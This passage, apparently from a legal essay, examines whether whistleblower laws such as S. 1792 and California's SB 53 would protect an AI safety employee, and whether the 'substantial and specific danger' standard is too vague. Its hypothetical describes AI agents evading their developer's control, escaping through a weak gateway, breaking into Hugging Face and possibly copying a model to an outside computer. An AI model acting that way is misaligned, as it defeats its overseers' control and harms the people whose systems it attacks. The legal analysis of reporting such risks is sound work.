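The hospitals matter because most of these laws protect reports of danger to public health or safety. A break-in at a software platform may cost money and expose private data without putting anyone in physical danger. If the employee had predicted only what happened to Hugging Face, a court might have found that she had not described a danger these laws cover. S. 1792 would help her because it also covers dangers to national security.

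SB 53 fits the behaviour well but sets a very high threshold. The agents evaded their developer's control, and an escape followed by a break-in looks like a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Before the test, however, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe in a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Knowing that the gateway was weak would not have been enough, because she would also have needed to know what the agents could do once they were outside.

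Under S. 1792 she could also report the gateway as a security vulnerability. The bill requires that a "person" could acquire the technology, so agents escaping is not enough. But the same gap may also allow intruders to get in, or an agent to copy the model to a computer that somebody else controls. If she said so, even the short message might be protected.

The later break-in would help her persuade a jury, but as with Livingston's forecast, hindsight should not decide the claim.

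### Is "danger" too vague?

An employer can't look up whether a model is a substantial danger the way it can check a filing deadline, and AI researchers regularly disagree about it. Members of a safety team are paid to describe risks, so almost any memo they write might turn out to be protected, and the company would have no reliable way to tell which memos were. The Federal Circuit acknowledged a similar difficulty in 2008, when Judge Prost wrote that almost any decision about police funding could be said to create some risk to the public.

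Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the words "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts have not made employees wait for a catastrophe. The decisions also give some guidance, since the Merit Systems Protection Board excludes a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing. Chambers gave the same reporter a remark about the parkway and a budget figure, and only the remark was protected.

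The standard's long use shows that agencies can work under it, but not that its outcomes are easy to predict. When the Board reconsidered Chambers's case under the correct test, its two members disagreed about whether the parkway statement was protected. By the time the Federal Circuit decided the question, she had been out of her job for more than six years.

The uncertainty is harder on employees than on employers. A company can comply without knowing exactly which warnings the law protects, by not punishing people who raise safety concerns, but an employee has to guess whether her warning is protected before she gives it. Companies have a stronger interest in knowing which disclosures are protected when someone takes confidential information outside. S. 1792 allows for this by protecting reports to the government, to Congress and within the company. It would not protect someone who went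 to a newspaper, as Chambers did.

SB 53's figure of 50 people is precise, but an employer learns little from it, because nobody can say in advance whether an accident with a new model would injure 40 people or 60. It would be more useful to require the kind of detail Chambers gave when she named the road and said how many officers it was short.
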